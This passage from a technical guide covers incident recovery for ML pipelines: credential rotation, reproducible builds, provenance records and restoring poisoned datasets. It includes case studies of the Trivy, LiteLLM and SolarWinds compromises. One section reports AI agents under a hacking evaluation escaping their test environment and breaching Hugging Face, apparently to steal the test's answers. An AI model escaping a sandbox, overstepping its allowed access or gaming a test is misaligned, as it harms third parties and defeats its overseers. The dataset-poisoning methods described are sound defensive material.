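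Replacing 125 servers would be hard to justify without evidence that the intruder had altered their firmware. Reinstalling the firmware on all of them is more proportionate, although a highly capable attacker might be able to make altered firmware survive reinstallation.

Shared storage can undo a rebuild in a much simpler way. On many clusters, each engineer's home folder is on shared storage and contains a list of the keys that give access to their account. If the intruder adds a key to one of these lists, and the company reinstalls all 125 servers but reconnects them to the same storage, the intruder can log in to every server as that engineer without malware.

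According to noze, the intruder at Hugging Face used a key it had found to enrol a compromised machine in the company's private network. Reinstalling that machine would not have removed it from the network's list of devices or disabled the key.

### Replacing credentials

The company first needs an inventory of every credential the intruder could have read, even if there is no evidence that the intruder used it. Credentials may be in configuration files, source code, notebooks, the memory of running programs or the control plane's database. Perry and colleagues advise replacing keys in files the attacker could reach, even if nobody can prove the attacker opened them. Their advice also covers keys that encrypt stored data. If the intruder has taken one of these, the company has to encrypt the data again with a new key.

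An inventory based on a quick search can miss most of what the intruder took. At Hugging Face, noze reports, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the intruder had encoded its traffic. Investigators found the rest after they worked out how to decode the traffic. The intruder had also copied a signing key and used it to make its own valid tokens. These would not have appeared on any list of tokens the company had issued, so the only way to cancel them all was to replace the key.

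After making the inventory, the company revokes the old credentials so that systems no longer accept them. Perry and colleagues recommend starting with administrator credentials, accounts known to be compromised and accounts with access to sensitive resources. The company should also prioritize any credential that can be used to read other credentials.

In routine maintenance, engineers usually create a new credential, switch programs over to it and then revoke the old one. This avoids an interruption, but both credentials work for a while, which is dangerous after an intrusion. Suppose an intruder has a token that can read the company's store of secrets. If engineers put a new database password in the store on Monday but don't revoke the token until Thursday, the intruder can read the new password in between and still get into the database after Thursday.

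Revoking the old credentials before issuing new ones is safer, but it causes an interruption. The interruption does little harm if the training run is already paused. For a service that has to keep answering customers, the company can issue new credentials on a rebuilt system that doesn't accept the old ones, move the customers across, and then revoke all the old credentials at once. In either case, it should create the new credentials on rebuilt machines, because an intruder who still controls the machine that creates them can copy them immediately.

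Finally, engineers should try each old credential to confirm that it no longer works. Some systems keep accepting a credential for a while because they have stored an earlier approval. Changing a password may also leave existing sessions open, so a stolen session cookie like the one at CircleCI could keep working until the system ended the session. Engineers should also set an alert for any later attempt to use an old credential. A successful attempt would show that they hadn't fully revoked it, while a failed one could come from a forgotten program or an intruder trying to return.

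New passwords also need to be unpredictable. Perry and colleagues point out that an attacker who has cracked a user's old passwords may guess that "password2020" follows "password2019".

### Trivy: an incomplete replacement

Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials after one intrusion and suffered another 18 days later. In late February 2026, attackers exploited an error in the settings of Trivy's automated build system and stole a token with broad permissions. On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the incident and replaced credentials. On 19 March, attackers used a compromised service account to publish the infected version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for an add-on that runs Trivy inside other projects' build systems. Projects that used those labels then ran the attackers' code, which stole those projects' credentials too.

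Accounts differ on what went wrong with the replacement. Boost Security Labs' *20 Days Later* (2026), an early analysis by outside researchers, suggested that the team might never have replaced the stolen token, but the researchers said they had not yet validated every detail. Aqua Security says the replacement "was not fully comprehensive" and that the attackers kept access through credentials that were still valid.

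GitHub's security advisory on the attack, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), puts more emphasis on timing. The team didn't revoke all the credentials at once, and the work took a few days. The advisory says the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials during that period, but it doesn't say that this happened.

The team could have made both mistakes. According to both accounts, some old credentials still worked after the replacement began, but neither account shows whether the attackers returned with a credential the team had missed or with a new one they had stolen. A full inventory would have kept the team from missing any, and the attackers couldn't have stolen a new one if the team had revoked all the old ones together.

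The second response was incomplete too. Aqua Security says the team identified and contained the attack on 19 March about three hours after it began, but GitHub lists the add-on as dangerous until the following morning, about 12 hours after the start. On 22 March, attackers used separately compromised credentials to put two more infected versions on Docker Hub, a service for sharing container images. The same day, someone made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. Aqua noticed the new activity while bringing in Sygnia, an outside incident-response company, and concluded that the attackers had regained access. An inventory therefore has to include every service on which an organisation can publish, even if the intrusion began on another one.

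Aqua Security then locked down all the automated jobs, service accounts and tokens in its open-source organisation and began to rely less on long-lived tokens. Forgetting to revoke a token does less harm if it expires after an hour, but short lifetimes don't help if the intruder can keep requesting new tokens. Aqua says it has found no sign that the attack affected its commercial products, which it builds on a separate system that shares no secrets or signing systems with the open-source project. The same campaign reached LiteLLM on 24 March, according to Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

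### Hugging Face: rebuilding when investigators were unsure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. They used malicious datasets to run code on the servers that process the site's datasets, then gained control of several internal clusters. Breached.company (2026), which compares the later investigations, says there was more than one agent, although early reports described only one.

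Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that, while stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the attacker's own logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. Investigators matched these logs with Hugging Face's own and reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. That figure covers only the actions they could recover. According to noze, 44% of them took place on 11 July.

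Investigators used a language model to sort the actions and decode hidden commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. They then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

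Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. This is more than the first disclosure suggested, which said that the company had rebuilt the compromised nodes (individual machines in its clusters). The agents had scattered code from the hacking test across the machines, and investigators couldn't distinguish it from real rootkits. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* adds that the team rebuilt a system whenever there was any doubt.

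Lee concludes that rebuilding from known-good images is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly false. He co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for it accordingly. His conclusion makes sense for the machines, because rebuilding them removed the need to identify every suspicious file. But Hugging Face still had to reconstruct the attack to find out which credentials the agents had taken and whether they had altered anything that users download. The rebuild also required clean images. The post-mortem credits "immutable infrastructure", the practice of replacing machines instead of modifying them, which makes such images more likely to exist.

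Hugging Face also fixed the two flaws in its dataset processing, through which another malicious dataset could have compromised the rebuilt machines. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and recommended that users replace their access tokens.

As part of the recovery, Hugging Face tightened its admission controls, the rules a cluster applies before it accepts a new job. Such rules can reject a job that asks for access to the whole disk of the machine it runs on. One of the intruder's jobs had that access, according to noze. Hugging Face also stopped containers from reaching the cloud service that gives each machine its credentials.

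Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and heard that they no longer worked. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. This quarantine stops the model from running but keeps it as evidence. OpenAI also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and said it would notify the services' owners. JFrog, which makes the software the agents exploited to escape the test environment, fixed the flaw in a new version.

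In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on the site. It also said that its software supply chain, meaning its container images and published packages, "was verified clean". The claim about public models means that investigators had found no sign of changes by 16 July. The reliability of that finding depends on how complete the logs were and how thoroughly the investigators had searched them.

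The claim about the supply chain is stronger because it implies a comparison with a known-good record. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical report that followed on 27 July, the images and packages matched their expected hashes. This is good evidence that nobody replaced them after Hugging Face recorded those hashes.

Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that an intruder can have write access even if no unauthorised package ever goes out. According to noze, this intruder had write access to Hugging Face's source code, but the company's review found no unauthorised changes. That review matters as much as the hashes, because hashes would not reveal changes made to the code before a build.

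By 27 July, Hugging Face was also more definite about the public files. Its summary, quoted by Schneier, says that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the hacking test, and that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. OpenAI, JFrog, and outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research have since published their own accounts, and Breached.company says that all of them agree on the forensic evidence. Agreement about the course of the attack is weaker evidence that the other files are unaffected than a check of every file would be. Anyone who uploaded a model before the intrusion and kept a copy can check their own files by comparing hashes.

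## Rebuilding software and checking it with reproducible builds

After rebuilding its machines, the company needs software to run on them. The old packages and container images may contain the intruder's changes, and the intruder may also have controlled the server that built them. Most software is quick to rebuild, so rebuilding it is usually better than cleaning it.

Engineers still need evidence that the new copy is sound, and investigators need to know whether the old one was, because earlier training jobs ran on it. Reproducible builds can help with both.

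### Restoring packages and container images

Engineers start by listing every package and image that the pipeline uses. They can download most packages again from outside sources, chiefly PyPI, the main public index of Python software. They should pin each one by recording in a lock file the exact version and hash they will accept. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, recommends running pip, Python's standard installer, in a mode that rejects any file whose hash is not in the lock file.

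Requesting a package by version number gives less protection than requesting it by hash, because an intruder who controls the company's package store can put a different file behind the same number. Container images requested by label have the same weakness. During the attack on Trivy, a project that requested an earlier version by its hash would have kept getting that version even after the labels were redirected.

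If engineers write the lock file by hashing the packages in the old package store, they may record the hash of an altered package, and pip will then accept only that altered package. It is safer to take the hashes from PyPI or from a copy of the lock file that was saved outside the compromised systems before the intrusion. Pinning also does not protect against a version that was already malicious when engineers pinned it.

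For the company's own packages, engineers review every change to the source code since the last version they trust, then build from the reviewed source on a fresh machine. They should start with an empty build cache, because build systems reuse compiled code and an old cache could put the intruder's code into a new package even if the source is clean. Before compiling, engineers should also download all the inputs, check their hashes, and cut off the builder's network access. Otherwise, a build script could download something they haven't checked.

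They then compare each new file with the one the company was using. If the two are identical, they can keep the old file. If not, they use the new one and quarantine the old one as evidence.

Suppose the company in the example run uses 400 packages and wrote 20 of them, and each of those 20 takes 15 minutes to build. One builder would need five hours to build the 20, during which the idle GPUs would cost $10,000. Ten builders would need half an hour, which would reduce the idle cost to $1,000. The source review will probably take longer than either build.

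Engineers can't rebuild some of NVIDIA's libraries for running models on GPUs, because NVIDIA releases them only as compiled files. They have to download these libraries again and check them against the hashes or signatures that NVIDIA publishes.

### Why two builds of the same source differ

A reproducible build gives bit-for-bit the same output whenever the same source is built in the same specified environment. Most builds aren't reproducible unless someone has worked to make them so, because details of the machine and the time of the build end up in the output.

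| Cause | How it changes the output | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | An archive records when the build wrote each file | Use one fixed time, usually that of the last source change |
| File order | Disks list the same files in different orders, and the archive follows the disk | Sort the names by a fixed rule before packing |
| Paths | The compiler writes the name of the build folder into debugging information | Build in the same folder everywhere, or have the compiler replace the name |
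| Compiler version | A newer compiler chooses different machine instructions | Record and install the exact version of every tool |
| Processor | The build detects the machine's processor and tunes the code to it | Name the target processor in the settings |
| Random values | Some programs order items differently on each run | Set a fixed starting value for the random numbers |

Many build tools now read the fixed time from SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a setting the Reproducible Builds project introduced so that each tool would not need its own. The processor setting is especially relevant to machine learning packages because their authors often tune numerical code for particular chips.

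Container images are also difficult to reproduce because their recipes often install the latest version of some package, which may have changed between day 38 and day 55. Engineers can instead install from a dated archive, such as Debian's archive of past packages. They also have to give every file in the image a fixed timestamp.

When two outputs still differ, engineers can use diffoscope, which unpacks both files and shows where they differ. The cause is often harmless, but engineers have to explain each difference before they ignore it, because a malicious change would also appear as a difference.

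### Comparing two independent builders

Suppose the company sends the same source and the same list of tools to two builders. Builder A is on the new recovery network, and builder B is at another cloud provider under a different administrator. On the first attempt, A's output has the hash 7c1e and B's has 90ab (hashes here are invented and shortened). Diffoscope shows that the code is the same but the archives record different build times, 14:02 and 16:30. After engineers set a fixed build time, both outputs have the hash 4d2f.

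If the company set that fixed time before the intrusion, it can also compare the new outputs with the files its pipeline was using.

| Package | Builder A | Builder B | File in use on day 55 | What engineers should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | 4d2f | 4d2f | 4d2f | Keep the file |
| Data loader | b81c | b81c | 33e0 | Replace the file and trace the jobs that used it |
| Image resizer | 91aa | c0d7 | 91aa | Find out why the builders disagree |

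The tokeniser, which splits text into pieces for the model, is sound as long as its source is, even if the old server built it on day 50, while the intruder was inside. This is a major advantage over snapshots, which are only as trustworthy as the company's estimate of when the intrusion began.

The old data loader wasn't built from the reviewed source in the specified environment. Diffoscope might reveal an extra function that changes some examples before they reach the GPUs. If the file dates from day 44, the company should suspect every training job that has used it since, even if the dataset on disk is intact.

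The image resizer is harder to judge because builder A's output matches the old file but builder B's does not. B may have a different processor, or A and the old server may share an altered compiler. Two builders with the same administrator, system image and tools might have produced identical files, leaving the problem undetected.

A company that starts making its builds reproducible after an intrusion will find that most of its old files don't match the rebuilt ones, because the old files contain old build times and paths. Engineers can reproduce the original build times and paths, or strip out the details that vary before comparing the files. Both methods require more judgement than comparing hashes, and an intruder could hide a change in a detail that the comparison ignores.

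Independent builders can produce matching results from malicious source code. If the intruder edited the data loader's source code, or if every builder downloads the same malicious dependency, the builds will still match. Anyone who built XZ Utils 5.6.1 from its official release archive would have built the backdoor too. Comparing the archive with the project's public repository would have helped, because the archive contained a build script that the repository did not. But the hidden code was in the repository, disguised as test data, so reviewers would still have had to work out what the script did.

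### Thompson's compiler attack and Wheeler's test

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reviewing source code may not be enough. A compiler is itself a program, and engineers usually compile a new version with the old one. Thompson altered a compiler in two ways. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled a clean copy of the compiler's own source, it added both alterations to the result.

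He could then delete the alterations from the source. Every later compiler would still contain them, because each one would insert them into the next. An engineer could read all the source of both programs and recompile everything, and the secret password would still work.

Two builders with the same altered compiler would produce identical outputs. David A. Wheeler's test for such a compiler, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different origin. His 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, covers the general case. In the simplest case, *A* is the suspect compiler, *s* is its published source and *T* is the second compiler. *A(s)* is the program that *A* produces from *s*.

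1. Compile *s* with *A*. If *A* really came from *s* and the build is reproducible, the result should be identical to *A*.
2. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *X* = *T(s)*. Its machine code will differ from that of *A*, because *T* chooses different instructions, but it should do the same job.
3. Compile *s* with *X* to get *Y* = *X(s)*.
4. Compare *Y* with *A* bit for bit.

If *A* is unaltered, *A* and *X* are two builds of the same program, so they produce the same output from the same input, and *Y* equals *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's alteration, it passes step 1 by copying the alteration into its output. But *X* doesn't contain the alteration and can't put it into *Y*, so the comparison in step 4 fails.

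*T* can have flaws or backdoors, as long as none of them affects the compilation of *s* in the same way as the alteration in *A*. A match doesn't rule out malicious code hidden in *s* itself. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used C compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

Few companies need to run this test after an ordinary intrusion. An intruder who altered a build server's compiler probably did so only on that server, so reinstalling the compiler from a hash-checked copy removes the change. In 2015, for example, some developers unknowingly built malicious iPhone apps because they had downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's development software, from unofficial sites. An official copy would have solved the problem. The test makes more sense for organisations that distribute compilers.

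It also can't cover a whole machine learning pipeline. NVIDIA doesn't publish the full source of its compiler for GPU code, so outsiders can't rebuild it themselves.

### SolarWinds: a build altered between source and signature

The attackers who put the backdoor in SolarWinds Orion inserted it during the build, so they didn't need to alter a compiler or leave anything in the source repository. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, described their method in January 2021. A program it called SUNSPOT ran on the build machine and checked every second whether a compilation had started. When SUNSPOT detected a build of Orion, it replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, then put the original back after the build finished.

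SUNSPOT also checked the hash of the original file before replacing it. If SolarWinds' developers had changed that file, the attackers' version might have broken the build, and the failure could have led someone to investigate. SolarWinds then signed the resulting software as usual and began sending it to customers in March 2020. The company later estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version, although the attackers exploited far fewer.

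A review of SolarWinds' source repository would not have revealed the attack on Orion, and customers who checked the software's signature would have found it valid. If Orion's builds were reproducible, someone could have detected the attack by building Orion on a machine the attackers hadn't reached and comparing the result with the released file.

SolarWinds later redesigned its builds along these lines. In 2022 it announced its Next-Generation Build System, which it said uses temporary environments that delete themselves after each task and produces the same output every time. The system also runs builds in parallel to compare their results, and it records every step. An attacker would now have to alter each parallel build in the same way before its environment is deleted.

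This is a good defense against SUNSPOT, but Orion's source is private, so customers can't rebuild the product themselves and have to trust the company's description of its build process. The parallel builds also give less protection if the same administrator account can change all of them.

### Provenance records and SLSA

Many packages don't build reproducibly, and users often lack the time or the source code to rebuild those that do. Checking a provenance record, which identifies the source and the process that produced a file, takes less work than rebuilding the file. The main standard for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF project.

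Under SLSA, the platform that runs the build signs the record, so the signature doesn't depend on the developers, any of whom might have had a password stolen. But a valid signature proves only that the platform issued the record. The person or program deciding whether to accept the file still has to compare the record's fields with values fixed in advance.

| Field in the record | What to compare it with |
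|---|---|
| Hash of the output | The hash of the file that arrived |
| Identity of the build platform | A list of platforms the verifier trusts, each with its signing identity |
| Type of build | The type the project normally uses |
| Build parameters, such as the source repository, version and workflow | The exact values expected for this package |
| Dependencies | The lock file, if the record lists them |

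A workflow is a file of instructions for an automated build. The comparison between the record and the expected values has to be exact, and a program should make it, because people easily overlook a changed character in a familiar name. The expected values must also come from outside the record, because a verifier that takes the repository's name from the record it is checking will accept any repository.

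SLSA's build levels describe how hard it is to forge the record. Level 1 requires a record, but it may be unsigned, and anyone who can alter the package may also be able to falsify the record. At Level 2, a hosted build platform creates and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from each other and keep build steps from accessing its signing key. An attacker using a developer's stolen account could then run a malicious build but couldn't easily make the platform sign a false record of it.

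None of these levels means that the code is harmless. A Level 3 platform that builds malicious source will still sign an accurate record of the build. If attackers control the platform, as they controlled SolarWinds' build machine, they may also be able to issue a record that names the right repository for a file containing their own code. Rebuilding from that repository elsewhere could still reveal that the file doesn't match its source.

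Version 1.2 of the standard, from late 2025, added separate levels for how a project manages its source code. The highest level requires two people to review changes.

### How many packages offer either check

Reproducibility varies greatly between kinds of software. Debian's tests reproduce well over 90% of its packages after more than a decade of work. Benedetti and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems* (2025), tested a sample of 4,000 packages from each of six package indexes. Every sampled package from npm, the main JavaScript index, built reproducibly, but only about 12% of those from PyPI did. The shared packaging tools caused most of the failures, and fairly simple changes to those tools produced very high rates in all six indexes. Most Python projects might therefore become reproducible without much work by their developers.

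PyPI reported that 17% of the files uploaded in 2025 came with an attestation, a signed statement that typically identifies the repository and workflow that published the file. Because this is a share of uploads, projects with frequent releases count more heavily. The figure also doesn't measure how often attestations are checked. When PyPI introduced them in 2024, pip did not check them by default, so an ordinary installation would have gone ahead with or without one.

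Google's OSS Rebuild project, which began in 2025, does some of this work for package authors. It rebuilds popular packages from PyPI and other indexes and checks whether they match the published versions, ignoring known harmless differences such as compression settings. It then publishes its own provenance records for those that match.

These figures cover packages of every kind, and the rate of reproducible builds may well be lower for machine learning packages with large amounts of compiled GPU code. After an intrusion, a company should expect to confirm some of its third-party packages by rebuilding them or checking their provenance, and to rely on pinned hashes for the rest.

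### LiteLLM in March: packages from outside the pipeline

Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, twice in 2026. They used different methods to get malware onto PyPI, but the official source code stayed clean both times.

The first began with the compromise of Trivy, which LiteLLM used to scan its code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify three weaknesses in their company's build system. The system didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version. It ran all its steps in one environment, so the scanner could read publishing credentials. Those credentials were also permanent. PyPI (2026) confirms that the attackers obtained an upload token through Trivy.

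On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. The packages searched for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that the security firm Hudson Rock later examined a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

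Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because its build used pinned dependencies. According to the Mozilla.ai article, the malicious code was only in the published package, so other users could not have found it by reading the code on GitHub. Comparing the package with the source would have revealed it.

LiteLLM made that comparison for its earlier releases. It downloaded the published files, computed their hashes, scanned them for known signs of the malware and compared their contents with the corresponding versions of the source. It then published a list of the releases it judged clean, with 20 Python packages going back to version 1.81.3 and 20 container images going back to 1.78.0. Veria Labs, an outside security firm, also reviewed the releases.

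The comparison with the source is better evidence than the scan, which could find only malware that investigators already knew about. The comparison is most convincing for the Python packages, because a container image also includes an operating system and third-party packages that are not in LiteLLM's source.

LiteLLM paused new releases, replaced its credentials and rebuilt its release process. It separated tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments, and on 30 March it announced version 1.83.0 from the new pipeline. It also began signing its container images. PyPI says the project adopted Trusted Publishers. Under this system, PyPI gives one named workflow a short-lived upload token, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent token that someone could steal.

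*LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade magazine *IT-Administrator*, describes further protections in place by October. Releases ran through a private repository, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish them.

### LiteLLM in October: a malicious release from the official pipeline

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at the company put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI coding agents. Staff noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

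It still worked on 10 October, when the attacker used it to enter the experimental system and steal a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. The attacker used the token to run workflows that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

The attacker then tried to change the release workflow to fetch the package's source from a different repository. The approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn them off. A release also needed two people, one to start it and one to approve it. The approval normally had to come from the account tied to the office laptop, but that week the company had temporarily let any two engineers start and approve a release so that it could ship fixes more often. The attacker started the release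 with one stolen token and approved it with another.

PyPI offered the compromised LiteLLM package from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the container images stayed available until 14:20. Help Net Security reports that the malware was in Python's startup files, so it ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. Using pip to remove the package would therefore have run the malware again. IT-Administrator reports LiteLLM's advice to delete the malicious files without starting Python, stop the background process and preferably rebuild the whole environment with version 1.106.2. Rebuilding was the better choice because the malware could also download more code.

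An exact check of the source repository's name would have rejected this release, even though the container image's signature was valid. The image's build records named the source as Berri-AI/litellm, according to an analysis by the security firm Socket that Help Net Security describes. The real repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen.

That check worked here, but the attacker controlled the release workflow that recorded the name, and a more careful attacker might have made it record the right one. IT-Administrator reports that the official source for 1.107.0 did not contain the malware, so comparing the package with that source would have been harder to defeat. LiteLLM had made this comparison for its old releases in March. Done before publication, it would have shown startup files that were not in the source, even if the package could not be reproduced bit for bit.

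The check would also have to run somewhere the attacker couldn't switch it off, because the attacker could use the owner's token to disable any rule inside LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the relaxed approval rule anyway, but they believe the attacker used separate accounts to leave fewer conspicuous entries in the logs. It would have been better to run the comparison in an independent service or the user's own installer.

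The March measures mainly protected against someone publishing from outside the pipeline. The October release came from the workflow that PyPI expected, so Trusted Publishers didn't block it and its signature was genuine. Isolating the build steps didn't stop an attacker who could rewrite them. The office laptop might have slowed the attacker down, but an owner could change the rule that required it. According to the Mozilla.ai article, Trusted Publishers entirely eliminate the earlier route of attack. The October attack doesn't contradict this, because it used a different route.

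Users could also have avoided both compromises by installing new versions only after they had been public for a day, since PyPI removed the malicious packages within two hours each time. Waiting works only if someone else finds the malware first, and it delays urgent security fixes unless engineers make exceptions.

After the October attack, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker hadn't reached. It then began revoking all tokens for internal systems and outside services, including those it had no evidence the attacker had seen. It replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and switched in November to signing without a stored key. Under this method, a signing service checks the workflow's identity and issues a certificate valid for a few minutes.

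The new method leaves no permanent signing key to steal, but it would still have signed the October release, because the official workflow requested the signature. However, its certificate can include the repository and the version of the workflow that ran, so a user who accepts only reviewed versions could reject an image made by a version that an attacker had changed.

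## Restoring datasets

Once the company has clean machines and software, it can decide what to do with its training data. It can restore a version from before the intrusion, drop everything that arrived or changed during it, or search the current data for poisoned items and remove only those. The first option is rebuilding, the third is cleaning, and the second mixes the two. None of them repairs a model that has already trained on altered data.

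### What each option needs and loses

| Option | What the company needs | What it loses | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | A complete snapshot that predates the intrusion | All later additions and corrections | Poison older than the snapshot |
| Drop what arrived or changed | Reliable arrival dates and hashes | Legitimate additions from the same period | Older poison, and gaps where the intruder deleted items |
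| Search and remove | A way to recognise poisoned items | Clean items that the search flags by mistake | Poisoned items that the search misses |

Suppose the company in the example run has a dataset of 10 million documents, and 40,000 of them arrived between day 41 and day 55. Dropping those loses 0.4% of the data, which would rarely make a noticeable difference to a large model. The company can therefore drop data from a much longer period in case the compromise began earlier. At the same rate of about 2,700 documents a day, dropping everything from the past 122 days, the median dwell time for espionage groups, would lose about 325,000 documents, or 3.3%. Rolling the model back that far would discard the entire training run.

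The loss matters more if the recent documents are the reason for training, as with a model that must answer questions about a product launched last month. In that case, the company can fetch those documents again from their suppliers and compare them with its own copies.

Restoring an earlier version also brings back anything the intruder deleted. This helps because an intruder can weaken a fraud detector just by removing most examples of one kind of fraud. But restoring also brings back records that the company had good reason to delete, such as personal data that someone had asked it to erase. Engineers have to repeat those deletions, and they should work from the original requests because the intruder may have added entries to the dataset's own log.

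### Versioned storage, hashes and change logs

Restoring a dataset requires an old version that nobody has changed. Many storage services have a write-once mode, which in its strictest form stops even an administrator from altering or deleting a file before a set date. TechTarget's *Data lakehouse ransomware recovery strategies for AI* recommends write-once storage for backups. Versions can share unchanged files, so keeping many of them doesn't have to take many times the space.

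Large datasets are often stored as tables spread over thousands of files, with a separate log that records which files make up each version. TechTarget warns that standard backup tools copy the data files without preserving this log, so engineers would have to reconstruct the table by hand. An intruder could also edit only the log, so that the current version includes files that engineers had removed. A company therefore needs to back up and hash the log as well as the data.

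A list of hashes kept outside the pipeline lets engineers find what has changed. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a list for 10 million documents needs only about 320 megabytes, and the company could easily keep one for every day of the run. Suppose engineers compare the day-55 dataset with the list from day 40 and find that 9,959,000 documents match, 1,000 have changed and 40,000 are new. They can keep the documents that match, restore the 1,000 changed ones from a snapshot and decide separately about the 40,000 new ones. This works only if the list has a hash for each document. With one hash per file, a single edit would make every document in that file suspect, which could mean 100,000 documents.

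Engineers can't tell from a hash who made a change. The Amazon Web Services guidance *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends recording who made each change, what they changed and when. With such a log, engineers can keep additions from a supplier's automatic feed and drop those from a compromised account. The log is much less useful if the intruder could edit it, or if investigators don't know which accounts the intruder used.

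AWS also recommends monitoring the data for unexpected shifts in its overall pattern. This can reveal a large change, such as the altered mix of sources in OpenSSF's example, but probably not 250 planted documents, which would be 0.0025% of the dataset.

### Datasets stored as lists of web addresses

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the images themselves. Restoring the list therefore doesn't restore the data, because the images at those addresses may have changed since someone compiled it.

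In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could buy expired website names and put new images at the addresses a dataset lists. Controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, would have cost no more than $60 a year. In a test on their own copy, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

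A company that still has its own download shouldn't rush to delete it and download everything again, because a fresh download might contain poison that the old copy doesn't. If the company recorded each image's hash when it downloaded them and stored the hashes safely, it can check the old copy against the hashes and keep the images that match.

Published hashes make a fresh download safer, but they can also make it much smaller. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images against its original hashes. Of these images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million, a third of the dataset, matched. Many of the mismatches may have come from harmless changes, such as resizing, but an exact check rejects them all. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design an image to pass it.

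Datasets drawn from Wikipedia have a different weakness because they use full copies of the site, which Wikipedia makes on a regular schedule. If a vandal edits an article just before the copy is made and an editor reverses the change ten minutes later, the copy still contains the vandalism. Ignoring obstacles such as blocked accounts, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English articles this way. An older copy therefore isn't necessarily cleaner than a newer one, but engineers can check doubtful articles against the site's public edit history.

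### Labels, human feedback and synthetic data

Labels are often stored in a separate file from the items they describe. An intruder who changes "spam" to "safe" for 500 messages leaves every message intact, so engineers need hashes of the labels too. If a contractor did the labelling, it may have copies of the labels the intruder couldn't reach. Otherwise, people can label the suspect items again.

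Human feedback, such as records of which of two answers people preferred, is harder to replace. The same people might choose differently a second time, and some may have been customers who have since left. If each record includes the account it came from, engineers can drop all the feedback from a compromised account.

Synthetic data is text or images generated by another model. If the intruder could change that model or its instructions, everything it generated afterwards is suspect. The company can regenerate the data with a known-good copy of the model if it kept the instructions and source documents.

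Synthetic data can also pass on poison from those source documents. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that when a model rewrote poisoned web text, it removed unnatural strings but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Engineers who drop a document should therefore also drop any synthetic text derived from it.

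### Search indexes

Many AI systems look up documents in an index while answering a question. The index stores an embedding of each passage, which is a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the system retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Many indexes also contain a copy of each passage, so a poisoned document can remain in use after engineers delete it from the document store.

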